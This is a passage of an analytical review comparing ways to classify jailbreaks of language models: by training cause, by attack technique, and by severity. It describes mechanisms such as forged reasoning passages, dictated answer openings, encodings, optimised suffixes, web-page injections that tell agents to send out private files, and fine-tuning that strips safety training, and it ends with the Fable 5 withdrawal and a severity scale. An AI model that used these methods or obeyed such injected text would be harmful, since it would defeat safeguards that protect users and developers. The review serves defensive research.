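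Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve either problem. The training method behind GPT-4 penalises a model for moving far from its pretrained version, so even safety training has to balance refusals against plausible text. A larger model also gains abilities that safety training has to cover. Safety classifiers must cover these abilities too, since a classifier that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

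All of this evidence is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge. They could not inspect or change the training of GPT-4 or Claude. Attacks designed from their two ideas worked, which gives the ideas some support, but other explanations might have led to the same attacks.

### Causes as regions of the training data

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) presents a full classification based on these ideas. The version published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026 has the same four categories.

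They picture all the pretraining text as one large domain. A much smaller domain inside it holds the preference data, the answers that people have rated or compared to teach the model which ones to give. Some of these answers are helpful, some are harmful, and some are both. Each cause of jailbreaks corresponds to a region of this picture.

| Category | Region | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Where helpful and harmful answers overlap | Role-play, persuasion |
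| Mismatched generalisation | Pretraining text that the preference data does not cover | Ciphers, rare languages, harmful text inside an image |
| Adversarial robustness | Harmful requests that the preference data covers too thinly | Meaningless suffixes found by automated search, small rewordings |
| Mixed | Two or more of these regions | Scrambled letters inside a role-play |

Peláez-González and colleagues say that classifying jailbreaks by their causes in training explains why they succeed, while a list of techniques only describes how people write them. For example, it explains why new jailbreaks keep appearing. People have to produce preference data by hand, so it can never cover everything in the pretraining data. These gaps result from the method itself, and even a more careful developer would leave them.

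The taxonomy also suggests where to look for new jailbreaks. When developers add a new kind of input, such as images, they can collect pretraining data from the web much faster than people can write preference data, so the uncovered region should grow. A list of techniques would have no entry for image attacks until someone published one.

The taxonomy divides mismatched generalisation by where the attacker intervenes. Usually the attacker changes the request. But some interfaces also let people write the beginning of the model's answer or change how the model picks its words, and a filter on requests will not help against attacks that use these features. The vendor can close this route by removing the feature. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the option to begin Claude's answer in its 4.6 models. Removing a feature does not change the model's training, so the weakness could remain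 even though outsiders can no longer reach it this way.

The borders between regions are not always clear. Adversarial robustness covers requests with too little preference data and mismatched generalisation covers requests with none, but no threshold separates the two. Only the developer can look at the data, so outsiders have to guess which class applies.

The dispute over Fable 5 shows that another pair of classes can be hard to tell apart. According to the security executive Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, the model refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code, and the researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand. Moussouris called these requests defensive and said nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. On her reading, the case belongs in the overlap between helpful and harmful answers, if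 it was a jailbreak at all. But it could also count as mismatched generalisation, because the model refused one wording of the task and not another.

Zhou, Sun and Meng also complain, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (2026), that existing surveys emphasise "how" attacks work and say little about "why". They identify four types of vulnerability. Two come from training. The model is vulnerable to requests unlike its training data, and it has learned human habits such as deferring to authority. The other two arise while the model is running. In attention dilution, long or distracting text draws the model's processing away from the harmful part of a request. In prefix dependency, the model continues from what it has already written without reconsidering it.

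Zhou and colleagues applied these types to 43 attacks from 36 papers. All three researchers labelled every attack separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. In their table, 31 attacks have labels from more than one type, including two with labels from all four. The researchers concede that there is no principled way to determine how much each mechanism contributes to an attack's success. A developer who reads an entry with several types of label can't tell which repair to try first.

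### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a more specific cause in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Suppose a harmful answer begins with "Sure", and before safety training the model would write "Sure" with probability 0.9 and then complete the harmful answer with probability 0.9. Training lowers the first probability to 0.001 but doesn't change the second. The chance of a harmful answer falls to 0.001 × 0.9, or about one in 1,100, and the model looks safe in testing. But if an attacker can make the answer begin with "Sure", the chance rises to 0.9.

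Qi and colleagues found two signs that real models are like this. First, they took base models, which have had no safety training, and started their answers with a few words of apology and refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma-7B. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its apparent effect just by teaching a model to begin with a refusal. Second, they compared each base model with its safety-trained version, token by token, on harmful answers. Their predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens but were similar after that.

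They then tried to remove the cause by training the chat version of Llama-2-7B on artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful, then turns into a refusal. This taught the model to refuse at later points in the answer as well. They ran the attacks on the same 330 harmful requests before and after this training.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
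| Writing the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a suffix found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changing the settings for how the model picks words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

This is much better evidence than Wei and colleagues could get, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. The new training examples resembled the attacks in the top two rows, so the training's success against those attacks is unsurprising. The examples did not resemble the other two attacks, which would not be grouped together in a list of techniques, yet those became less effective as well. The suffix attack kept half its success rate, though, so either it has another cause too or the training only partly corrected the supposed one.

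The same cause may also explain attacks that are not jailbreaks. Anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) can undo its safety training. Qi and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with 100 harmful examples and six training steps, and the largest changes were again in the first tokens. When they fine-tuned on harmful examples using a method that mostly protected the first five tokens from change, the rate reached only 4.6%.

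Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, think that shallow training results from a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. Once an answer has started as a refusal, even a base model can predict the rest of the refusal fairly well, so the later tokens give training little to correct. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the influence of training on those predictions is at most proportional to √(2ε). In their measurements, however, the probabilities were around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to be informative, and they present the measurements as support for a weaker version of the idea. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already offered a similar explanation.

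Their theory predicts that an attacker can insert harmful text partway through an answer, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues let a model begin a refusal, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer, and asked the model to continue. This worked more than 75% of the time on two models. They then tested three kinds of extra training on Llama-2-7B by inserting harmful passages of 25 tokens. The attack succeeded 76.6% of the time after training on ordinary refusal examples, 18.4% after training with the method of Qi and colleagues, and 2.7% after training on insertions. The model trained on insertions also resisted harmful openings nearly as well as the model trained specifically against them, with attack success rates of 6.5% and 3.8% respectively.

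Lyu and colleagues say that the older method "transfers poorly" to insertions. That seems harsh, since the older method cut the success rate of insertions from 76.6% to 18.4%, but it does leave a gap. Their own method also cut the success rate of the suffix attack from 34.5% to 2.5%, on a different set of requests. On this one small model, then, the more general account of the cause led to a fix that worked more broadly.

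Other work broadly supports this view. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a new training method suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and models trained with it also resisted harmful openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates the view. The researchers took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserted it deep inside an answer, and the model's internal state then clearly differed between harmful and harmless text. Perhaps only the refusal is shallow, and the model can still recognize harm later in an answer.

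How far this applies to the newest models is less certain. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) says that safety training in current models is "known to be shallow", but its source is the 2024 work of Qi and colleagues. Most of the direct tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

### Text that sounds like a trusted speaker

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which Willison drew attention to in June 2026, proposes another cause. Developers use special markers to divide the text a model reads into roles, such as the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and data from tools. These roles carry different authority. For example, a model should act on the conclusions of its reasoning but should not obey a web page. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify a role mostly by how the text sounds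 and largely ignore the markers. They call this role confusion.

To test it, they had another model write passages that imitated the target's reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was acceptable. They added these passages to the user's message and tried 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Ordinary jailbreaks and plain requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. The forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 family.

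Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%). However, when the researchers rephrased the forged passages to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style of the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. The idea of competing objectives does not easily explain this drop, because the rephrased version gives the model the same reasons to comply.

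Ye and colleagues also measured the confusion directly. They trained a simple classifier to estimate each token's apparent role from the model's internal activity. The training data was the same web text wrapped in different markers, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When they marked an entire conversation about gardening as the user's, the classifier still rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning, the same as with the correct markers.

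Attacks succeeded more often as these ratings rose. Among 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% for the forged passages the classifier rated least like reasoning and 90% for those it rated most like reasoning. Half of these attempts used the rephrased versions, so this result partly repeats the earlier comparison. In a more independent test, on agents, the researchers hid the same command in web pages with 212 different framings. The command told the agent to send a private file to an outside server. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the command looked more like a user's message.

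Role confusion covers both kinds of attack, since the agent test is a prompt injection and the forged reasoning is a jailbreak. Technique lists usually separate the two, though one fix might help with both. But Ye and colleagues say role confusion can explain only jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted role, and they took their internal measurements on just four models.

### Five techniques sorted by cause

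The proposed causes can be compared by sorting the same techniques under each of them.

| Technique | Main proposed cause | Other causes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding a request | Mismatched generalisation | Attention dilution, for some ciphers |
| Role-play | Competing objectives | Learned human habits, attention dilution |
| Dictating how the answer begins | Competing objectives | Shallow safety training, mismatched generalisation |
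| Adding an optimised suffix | Adversarial robustness | Shallow safety training |
| Filling the prompt with faked examples of the model complying | Competing objectives | Role confusion, attention dilution, mismatched generalisation |

Encoding attacks are the easiest to classify by cause. Wei and colleagues, Peláez-González and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all attribute them to a lack of safety training on unusual text. Role-play attacks are also easy to classify in taxonomies that include competing objectives. Zhou and colleagues have no such class, and put an automated role-play attack under learned habits and attention dilution. Both explanations could be true of the same prompt.

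Dictating the opening of a model's reply fits several causes because each explains a different step. When an attacker asks the model for an agreeable opening, competing objectives explain why the model writes it, and shallow safety training explains why it does not refuse afterwards. If the attacker writes the opening through a developer's interface, only the second step needs explaining. Wei and colleagues accordingly class the request as competing objectives, while Peláez-González and colleagues class the attacker-written opening as mismatched generalisation. In CWE's terms this is a chain, and a record that lists the steps in order would remove most of the disagreement.

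The suffix attack is probably a chain as well. The search is usually for a string that makes an affirmative opening likely. A lack of robustness explains why a meaningless string can have that effect, and shallow safety training explains why the opening is enough.

Faked examples are harder to classify. Peláez-González and colleagues put them under competing objectives. Ye and colleagues mention them as a way of imitating the assistant's earlier turns, but did not test this. Rephrasing the faked answers could help decide between the two explanations. If role confusion is responsible, the attack should weaken when the answers stop sounding like the model, even if they are just as compliant.

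### Mixed attacks and very broad classes

One objection is that this approach repeats CWE's trouble with abstract labels. A developer can learn no more about what to repair from "mixed" than from "other", and "competing objectives" is about as broad as the pillars that MITRE tells people not to use as labels.

The objection holds for the mixed category, but the classification doesn't need that category. Peláez-González and colleagues list ten mixed attacks and give the components of each, so a record could name an attack's components instead of labeling it "mixed". The components don't quite form a composite in CWE's sense, because removing one may make a jailbreak less reliable without stopping it.

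A separate entry for a combination would make sense only if the parts do something together that they don't do alone. The results of Wei and colleagues allow a rough check. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of requests, the forbidden words on 25% and Base64 on 34%. If these successes were independent, at least one of the three would work on about 61% of requests, while the combined prompt worked on 56%. On Claude, the expected figure is about 48%, while the combined prompt worked on 66%. Combining the parts may therefore have added something on Claude but not on GPT-4, though with only 32 requests both differences could be due to chance.

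*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tested 70 requests in seven categories of harm on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found a larger effect. A table that contrasted good and bad answers, as if for teaching, succeeded in one category. When the prompt also asked the model to rate its own confidence, the attack succeeded in five. Adding an expert persona as well made no further difference.

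Shida and colleagues interpret this as mismatched generalisation, because safety training may have covered each element but not the combination. But they also give educational framing as an example of competing objectives, and they say the extra tasks overload the model, which sounds more like attention dilution. Their one experiment could therefore be classified under any of three causes, and the success rates do not show which is right.

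The breadth of the classes is a more serious problem. Wei and colleagues suggest that fully resolving competing objectives may require developers to stop adding safety after pretraining and build human values in from the start. A vendor responding to a jailbreak report can't do that. Shallow safety training is a more useful label because it suggests a change the vendor can make and test. CWE's solution would be to keep both, using the broad causes as parent classes for searching and counting and the narrower ones as labels for individual jailbreaks.

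This works less well for mismatched generalisation. Its narrower entries would have to name what the safety training failed to cover, such as Base64, a rare language or text inside images. Those are also the names of techniques, so a list of causes specific enough to show a developer what to train on may look much like a list of techniques.

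## The case for classes based on attack technique

If a detailed list of causes ends up naming techniques anyway, it may be simpler to sort jailbreaks by technique from the start. Anyone who receives a jailbreak report can see what the prompt does, for example that it contains Base64 or asks the model to play a character, even if the developer publishes nothing about the model's training. To establish the cause, they would need to do something like retrain a model and repeat the attacks, as Qi and colleagues did.

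### Names, gaps and agreement

Technique labels help because researchers keep describing the same attack under different names. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to collect the attacks mentioned in 932 papers. They found 6,366 mentions and, after merging duplicates, 2,521 distinct attacks. GCG, an automated search for suffixes that make a model comply, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers.

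A shared list can also reveal attacks that nobody is testing. Iyer and colleagues arranged 507 kinds of attack in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's aim and six columns for the type of technique. Three well-known benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. None of them includes attacks meant to disrupt a service, although one published attack of this kind made a model use 46 times as many tokens. The gap is smaller than the cell count suggests, because those six cells contain about 80% of the kinds of attack in the grid. Still, finding a row that these benchmarks miss is useful to someone designing the next one. Such a gap would be hard to find in a list of causes, which has entries only for attacks that someone has explained.

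People also seem to agree fairly well on technique labels. Two people who labelled the same 115 attacks chose the same cell of the grid for 86.1% of them. On the finest labels, their kappa was 0.70 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). With hundreds of labels, they would rarely agree by chance, so they probably picked the same label roughly 70% of the time. By comparison, NVD and Red Hat chose the same CWE entry for only 55.7% of vulnerabilities.

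Labellers agreed less about the technique than about the attacker's aim. When Iyer and colleagues had a second language model relabel 200 attacks, it chose the same aim (row) in 94.5% of cases, but the same aim and technique (cell) in only 80.5%. One likely reason is that they define each technique (column) by the layer of defence that an attack gets past, which a prompt doesn't show. For example, they put GCG's suffixes under obfuscation, which they define as getting past input filters, but Qi and colleagues used such suffixes successfully on a model with no input filter.

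### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has specified its list of techniques more carefully than most. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out this taxonomy, known as Jailbreak 0.7, in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. It covers attacks that someone with ordinary access can carry out in a single text prompt. It excludes attacks that take several turns, switch languages, or hide instructions in documents or tool outputs. Excluding multi-turn attacks could change the results considerably. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested the same models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks and found that adding the multi-turn attacks changed how the models ranked.

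Maple and colleagues call their taxonomy "mechanism-first", by which they mean that it sorts prompts by how they act on a model that is producing an answer, not by a defect in the model. A Base64 prompt belongs under encoding whether it works because safety training never covered Base64 or because the decoding distracts the model from the harm. In MITRE's vocabulary, these classes are attack patterns, not weaknesses.

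Maple and colleagues classify attacks by technique because many existing frameworks sort them by the harm that results. Such a framework might put an encoded request and a role-play prompt together under "policy evasion", so a tester could not tell which kind of prompt had got through. They treat harm as a separate dimension because an attacker can use the same technique to ask about weapons or to obtain someone's private data.

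To build the taxonomy, they drafted a tree and tried to place attacks from the 2015 to 2025 literature in it. When an attack fitted two places or none, they first tightened the definitions, and if that failed, they split or merged categories. They stopped when a full pass through the attacks required no changes. This process resembles Christey's review of the issues flagged "other" for PLOVER. The finished tree has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves.

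| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Rewrites the request but keeps its meaning | Plain perturbations; perturbations made for reuse |
| Encoding Abuse | Hides the request in an encoding or a rigid format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt Carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
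| Composition & Ordering | Arranges the parts of a prompt so that the whole gets through | Misleading context; requests assembled from fragments |

At each branch of the tree, a single rule separates the options. Suppose an attacker breaks up a sensitive word with stray punctuation. This is a perturbation, because the request still means the same thing. If the attacker edited the prompt by hand, it is a plain perturbation. The last rule separates changes to characters from changes to phrases, so the prompt goes in the leaf for character-level edits. Labellers need the rules because the boundaries aren't obvious. For example, replacing letters with look-alike Unicode characters is a character-level edit, but inserting invisible characters belongs to Encoding Abuse.

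Each prompt gets exactly one leaf. If it uses several techniques, the labeller chooses the dominant one, and if none is dominant, the prompt falls outside the taxonomy for now. Maple and colleagues want organisations to be able to build comparable sets of attacks and compare success rates, but a prompt in two categories would count twice. They also want old prompts to keep their labels when someone discovers a new technique, so they plan to add new leaves without moving existing ones. Data from CWE supports this, since the count for improper privilege management differed almost threefold depending on how MITRE treated its child entries.

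However, a rule that everything gets one label doesn't ensure that people will choose the same one, as Bishop and Bailey found with the early flaw taxonomies. Maple and colleagues want every split to depend only on what a labeller can see in the prompt, but at least one does not. Plain perturbations are edited by hand, while those in the other category are developed through automated rewriting or repeated testing to work in many settings. Paraphrases appear in both categories, and someone who finds one on a forum can't tell from the text how its author produced it.

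### Success rates by technique

MLCommons (2026) announced version 0.7 as "not a Benchmark release". Maple and colleagues held back results because they had not yet measured how the reliability of their automated judges varied between techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results in October 2026, from tests of eight open-weight models. Each model received 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

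| Category | Unsafe answers under attack |
|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% |
| Misleading context | Left out because of a problem with the judge |

Maple and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks that give the model a justification or a structure to fill in work better than those that disguise the wording of a request. If this is right, developers can use technique labels to decide which attacks to train against first.

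The evidence for this ranking is fairly weak, though. The benchmark has only twelve attacks across eight categories, so a category's average may largely reflect one or two attacks. Hong and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested 20 attacks on 11 models. On the models they ran locally, attacks that use another language model to search for prompts seemed to have an advantage, but it reversed when they excluded one method, GPTFuzzer.

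A low success rate may also mean the model didn't understand the prompt. Hong and colleagues looked for cases where a model answered a plain harmful request but gave no harmful answer once an attack rewrote it. This happened in 20.3% of cases on the five models they ran locally, most of them small, but in only 4.2% on the six models they reached through a developer's API. The attacks produced new harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both groups (21.2% and 20.4%). Maple and colleagues also think the success rate for encoding may be low because models couldn't decode the request. If so, encoding attacks could become more successful as models improve, even if nobody weakens the safeguards.

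The judge also makes errors. On answers that people had already labelled, it rated 16.4% of the unsafe ones safe and 37.9% of the safe ones unsafe. The second rate must have been lower in the benchmark itself, because the judge rated only about half that share of all answers unsafe. Its error rate must therefore depend on the kind of answer, and may well differ between techniques. Human raters agreed well (0.88) on whether a sample of 40 answers was unsafe, but this isn't evidence that people agree on the technique labels.

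Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the form of the jailbreak and refused because of it. Maple and colleagues expect more developers to train models to do this, and think it might not reduce useful abilities much. If so, developers could also defend against a technique class directly, without knowing why the technique works. But Wei and colleagues' results suggest caution, because other attacks still worked on Claude v1.3 even though it refused most role-play prompts.

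### Seven families from a red-teaming challenge

Giarrusso and colleagues developed another list of techniques from a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to make a model misbehave so that researchers can study how. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), their paper, sorts jailbreaks into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning.

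Impersonation, which includes role-play and invented personas, appeared in 696 of the challenge's dialogues, or 51.0%. This fits MLCommons' concern that well-known styles crowd out others in informal collections of attacks. A benchmark that sampled from these dialogues at random would mostly test impersonation. The figure measures how often participants tried impersonation, not how well it worked.

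The family names mix two kinds of label. "Impersonation" and "obfuscation" describe what the attacker does, while "cognitive overload" and "goal conflict" describe what supposedly happens in the model. Goal conflict sounds much like the competing objectives of Wei and colleagues. A prompt that asks the model to play a character with no rules could reasonably fit under either impersonation or goal conflict.

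Labels are also hard to translate from one list to another. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, splits the privilege escalation family across several of its own classes. The right class depends on whether the attacker claims to be an administrator, announces a special mode or relies on capital letters. Someone converting old records would need the original prompts, because the family label doesn't include these details.

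Some of these differences arise because researchers disagree about what a technique is. They have put optimised suffixes, for example, in quite different places:

| List | Where optimised suffixes go | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak 0.7 | Perturbations made for reuse | How the attacker changed the prompt, and for what purpose |
| Iyer and colleagues, list of attacks | Attack generation | How the attacker found the suffix |
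| Iyer and colleagues, grid | Obfuscation | Which defence the suffix gets past |
| Hong and colleagues | White-box optimisation | What access to the model the attacker had, and how they searched |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Outside the seven families, with other automated attacks | Whether a program generated the attack |

Someone who has only the prompt can see that it ends in a meaningless string, but not the search that produced the string or whether the attacker had access to a model's internals. So the argument that techniques are observable supports only lists that sort by the text of the prompt, and most technique-based lists also use other criteria.

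### Prompts that combine techniques

Attackers often use several techniques at once. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) notes that an earlier study of about 6,000 prompts collected in the wild identified combined tactics such as injection and deception. The 2026 paper instead sorts prompts by the cyberattack they would support, such as phishing. In MLCommons' terms, these categories are classes of harm, so they don't describe how a prompt works.

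A rule that assigns each prompt to a single leaf has to discard information about prompts that combine techniques. For example, Wei and colleagues combined an instruction to open agreeably, a ban on words of refusal and Base64 encoding in one prompt. Each part worked on GPT-4 by itself, so it's hard to call any of them dominant. A labeller following the rules of Jailbreak 0.7 would have to file the prompt under Base64, which hides the other two parts, or leave it out. Leaving out such prompts would remove some of the strongest attacks that Wei and colleagues tested. Maple and colleagues plan to cover compound attacks in a later version.

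Hong and colleagues instead give each attack every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations of techniques. But the counts then no longer add up to the number of attacks, and the success rate for encoding includes the effect of anything else in the same prompts.

The better rule depends on where the prompts come from. People who run a benchmark write or select their own prompts, so they can mostly keep each prompt to one technique, and the one-leaf rule then loses little information. People who track reported jailbreaks have to take the prompts as attackers wrote them, so they need several labels, and preferably a note of what each part of the prompt contributes.

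Recording every technique still wouldn't show which jailbreaks exploit the same defect, such as the dictated openings and optimised suffixes that Qi and colleagues weakened with a single change to training. One technique can also exploit several defects. Hong and colleagues think CodeChameleon, which hides the request by encoding it, exploits both how models handle unusual formats and how they prioritise instructions. If a developer fixed only the handling of formats, a variant of the attack might still work.

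### One list for attacks and another for weaknesses

Supporters of technique classes can reply that software security has the same problem and handles it with two linked lists, CAPEC for attack patterns and CWE for weaknesses. Each entry in one list can link to several in the other. A list of techniques then doesn't have to explain why an attack works, and it is still useful for giving attacks standard names and showing what testers have covered.

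MITRE's catalogue for AI, ATLAS, belongs on the attack side of this arrangement. It lists tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve) and techniques (how they do it) for attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. The security company HiddenLayer considers ATLAS useful at a high level but too coarse to guide defences against particular prompts. The company has published a more detailed taxonomy of prompt attacks, which it suggests placing beneath the prompt injection categories of frameworks like ATLAS. The leaves of Jailbreak 0.7 could probably go beneath ATLAS's jailbreak entry in the same way.

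*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also puts ATLAS at a different level from detection tools, describing it as a model of attacks for threat intelligence and red-teaming. For detection tools, the paper recommends a small, stable set of attack families, with code that assigns each alert to a family. A company can then add or replace detectors without relabelling its old alerts. This is another practical argument for technique classes, because the attacks a company wants to count change more slowly than the software it uses to detect them.

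Classifications by weakness are much less developed than classifications by technique. Hong and colleagues come closest to providing both, with separate taxonomies for attacks, defences and vulnerabilities, and they link each attack to the vulnerabilities it plausibly exploits. Yet several of their nine vulnerability classes are really techniques, such as "psychological manipulation" and "personification and role-play exploitation". A developer learns little from a record that links a role-play attack to a role-play vulnerability. CWE-89 was also once named after the attack, "SQL Injection", but MITRE could rename it after the programmer's mistake because people already knew what the mistake was.

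One of the nine classes, overreliance on user instructions, does describe a property of the model. Hong and colleagues define it as carrying out instructions regardless of their source or authority. It covers attacks as different as hidden text in a document and the hijacking of an agent, and it suggests what a developer would have to change. But Hong and colleagues warn that their labels alone do not establish causality, so a class like this is still an untested hypothesis about why the attacks work.

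## The case for rating severity first

A trivial jailbreak and a dangerous one can have the same cause or use the same technique, so classifying jailbreaks by either doesn't show a developer which to deal with first. The alternative is to start by rating how much harm each jailbreak makes possible. Developers and governments sometimes have to decide within days whether to restrict a model, and they may be able to do that without knowing why the attack worked. The best evidence for this view comes from the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

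### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and it went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of Amazon's report and applied export controls to both models on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

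CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the US used these powers to restrict an AI model for the first time after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said at the time that it had only "verbal evidence".

The dispute was mostly about how serious the finding was. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes a description of the test by Katie Moussouris, the security executive who defended the requests as ordinary repair work. The researchers used open-source code with known CVEs, plus new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. That makes the result look fairly mild, because the known flaws were already public and the planted ones existed only in the test. The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix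 this code' prompt* quotes her broader argument that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

Anthropic then tested other models and reports that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos 5. It classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as "minor", meaning that they mostly let through requests its classifiers block only as a safety margin. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

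### Decisions that don't depend on the cause

The people in this dispute needed to know what the jailbreak let an attacker do that they couldn't do before, not whether it was a case of competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. Anthropic answered that question within three weeks by giving the same tasks to weaker models, which was probably much easier than establishing the cause.

The possible responses also depend more on the harm than on the cause. CNAS lists several: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with a verified identity, and cutting off public access. If a jailbreak lets many more people carry out cyberattacks, governments can also help the likely targets strengthen their systems, and those targets need the help whatever the cause of the jailbreak.

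There will also be too many jailbreaks to treat each as an emergency. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some harmful ones. Better defences do help. CNAS cites a January 2026 test in which testers found no universal jailbreaks of an Anthropic defence in 1,700 hours of attempts, though they still found narrower ones. But in April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

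A government without a severity scale may demand that models have no jailbreaks at all. Myle reports in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that the White House asked for this. Taken literally, the demand would keep every leading model off the market. A scale would let officials say in advance which jailbreaks justify a withdrawal and which can wait for a routine fix.

Researchers who report jailbreaks would benefit too. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, he writes that these developers listen, but they contest the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. With a published scale, a researcher could at least ask which part of the rating a developer disputes.

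A severity scale alone would probably not have prevented the June crisis, because the two sides started from different evidence. CNAS therefore wants the US National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, to run a permanent process for new reports. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants and try them on models from across the industry before rating the severity. This process seems more important than the exact choice of scale, since a rating based on poor testing would be unreliable on any scale.

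### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published its draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). A reviewer begins by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
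| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

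The first axis, capability gain, depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows cybersecurity, whereas the third, ease of weaponisation, depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. Anthropic also lowers the capability score when much of the output is wrong. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred supposed flaws and only an expert can pick out the few real ones, the attacker still has to supply most of the expertise.

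If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops and rates the finding CJS-0, "informational". Otherwise the reviewer adds up the four scores, and the total determines an initial level of up to CJS-4. The levels above zero are low, medium, high and critical. Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, and Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit".

This helps explain both the addition and the rule about zero. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, so the total roughly represents the gain from one use, multiplied by the number of uses and by how easily people can find and carry out the attack. A gain of zero would make the product zero but not the sum, so without the rule, a famous and effortless jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high rating.

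Adding the scores also hides differences that affect how a developer should respond. A secret technique that greatly helps experts could have the same total as a well-known trick that helps a little with many tasks. The developer would want to keep the details of the secret technique confidential while working on a fix, which is no longer possible for the well-known trick. Anyone using the scale should therefore publish the four scores as well as the level.

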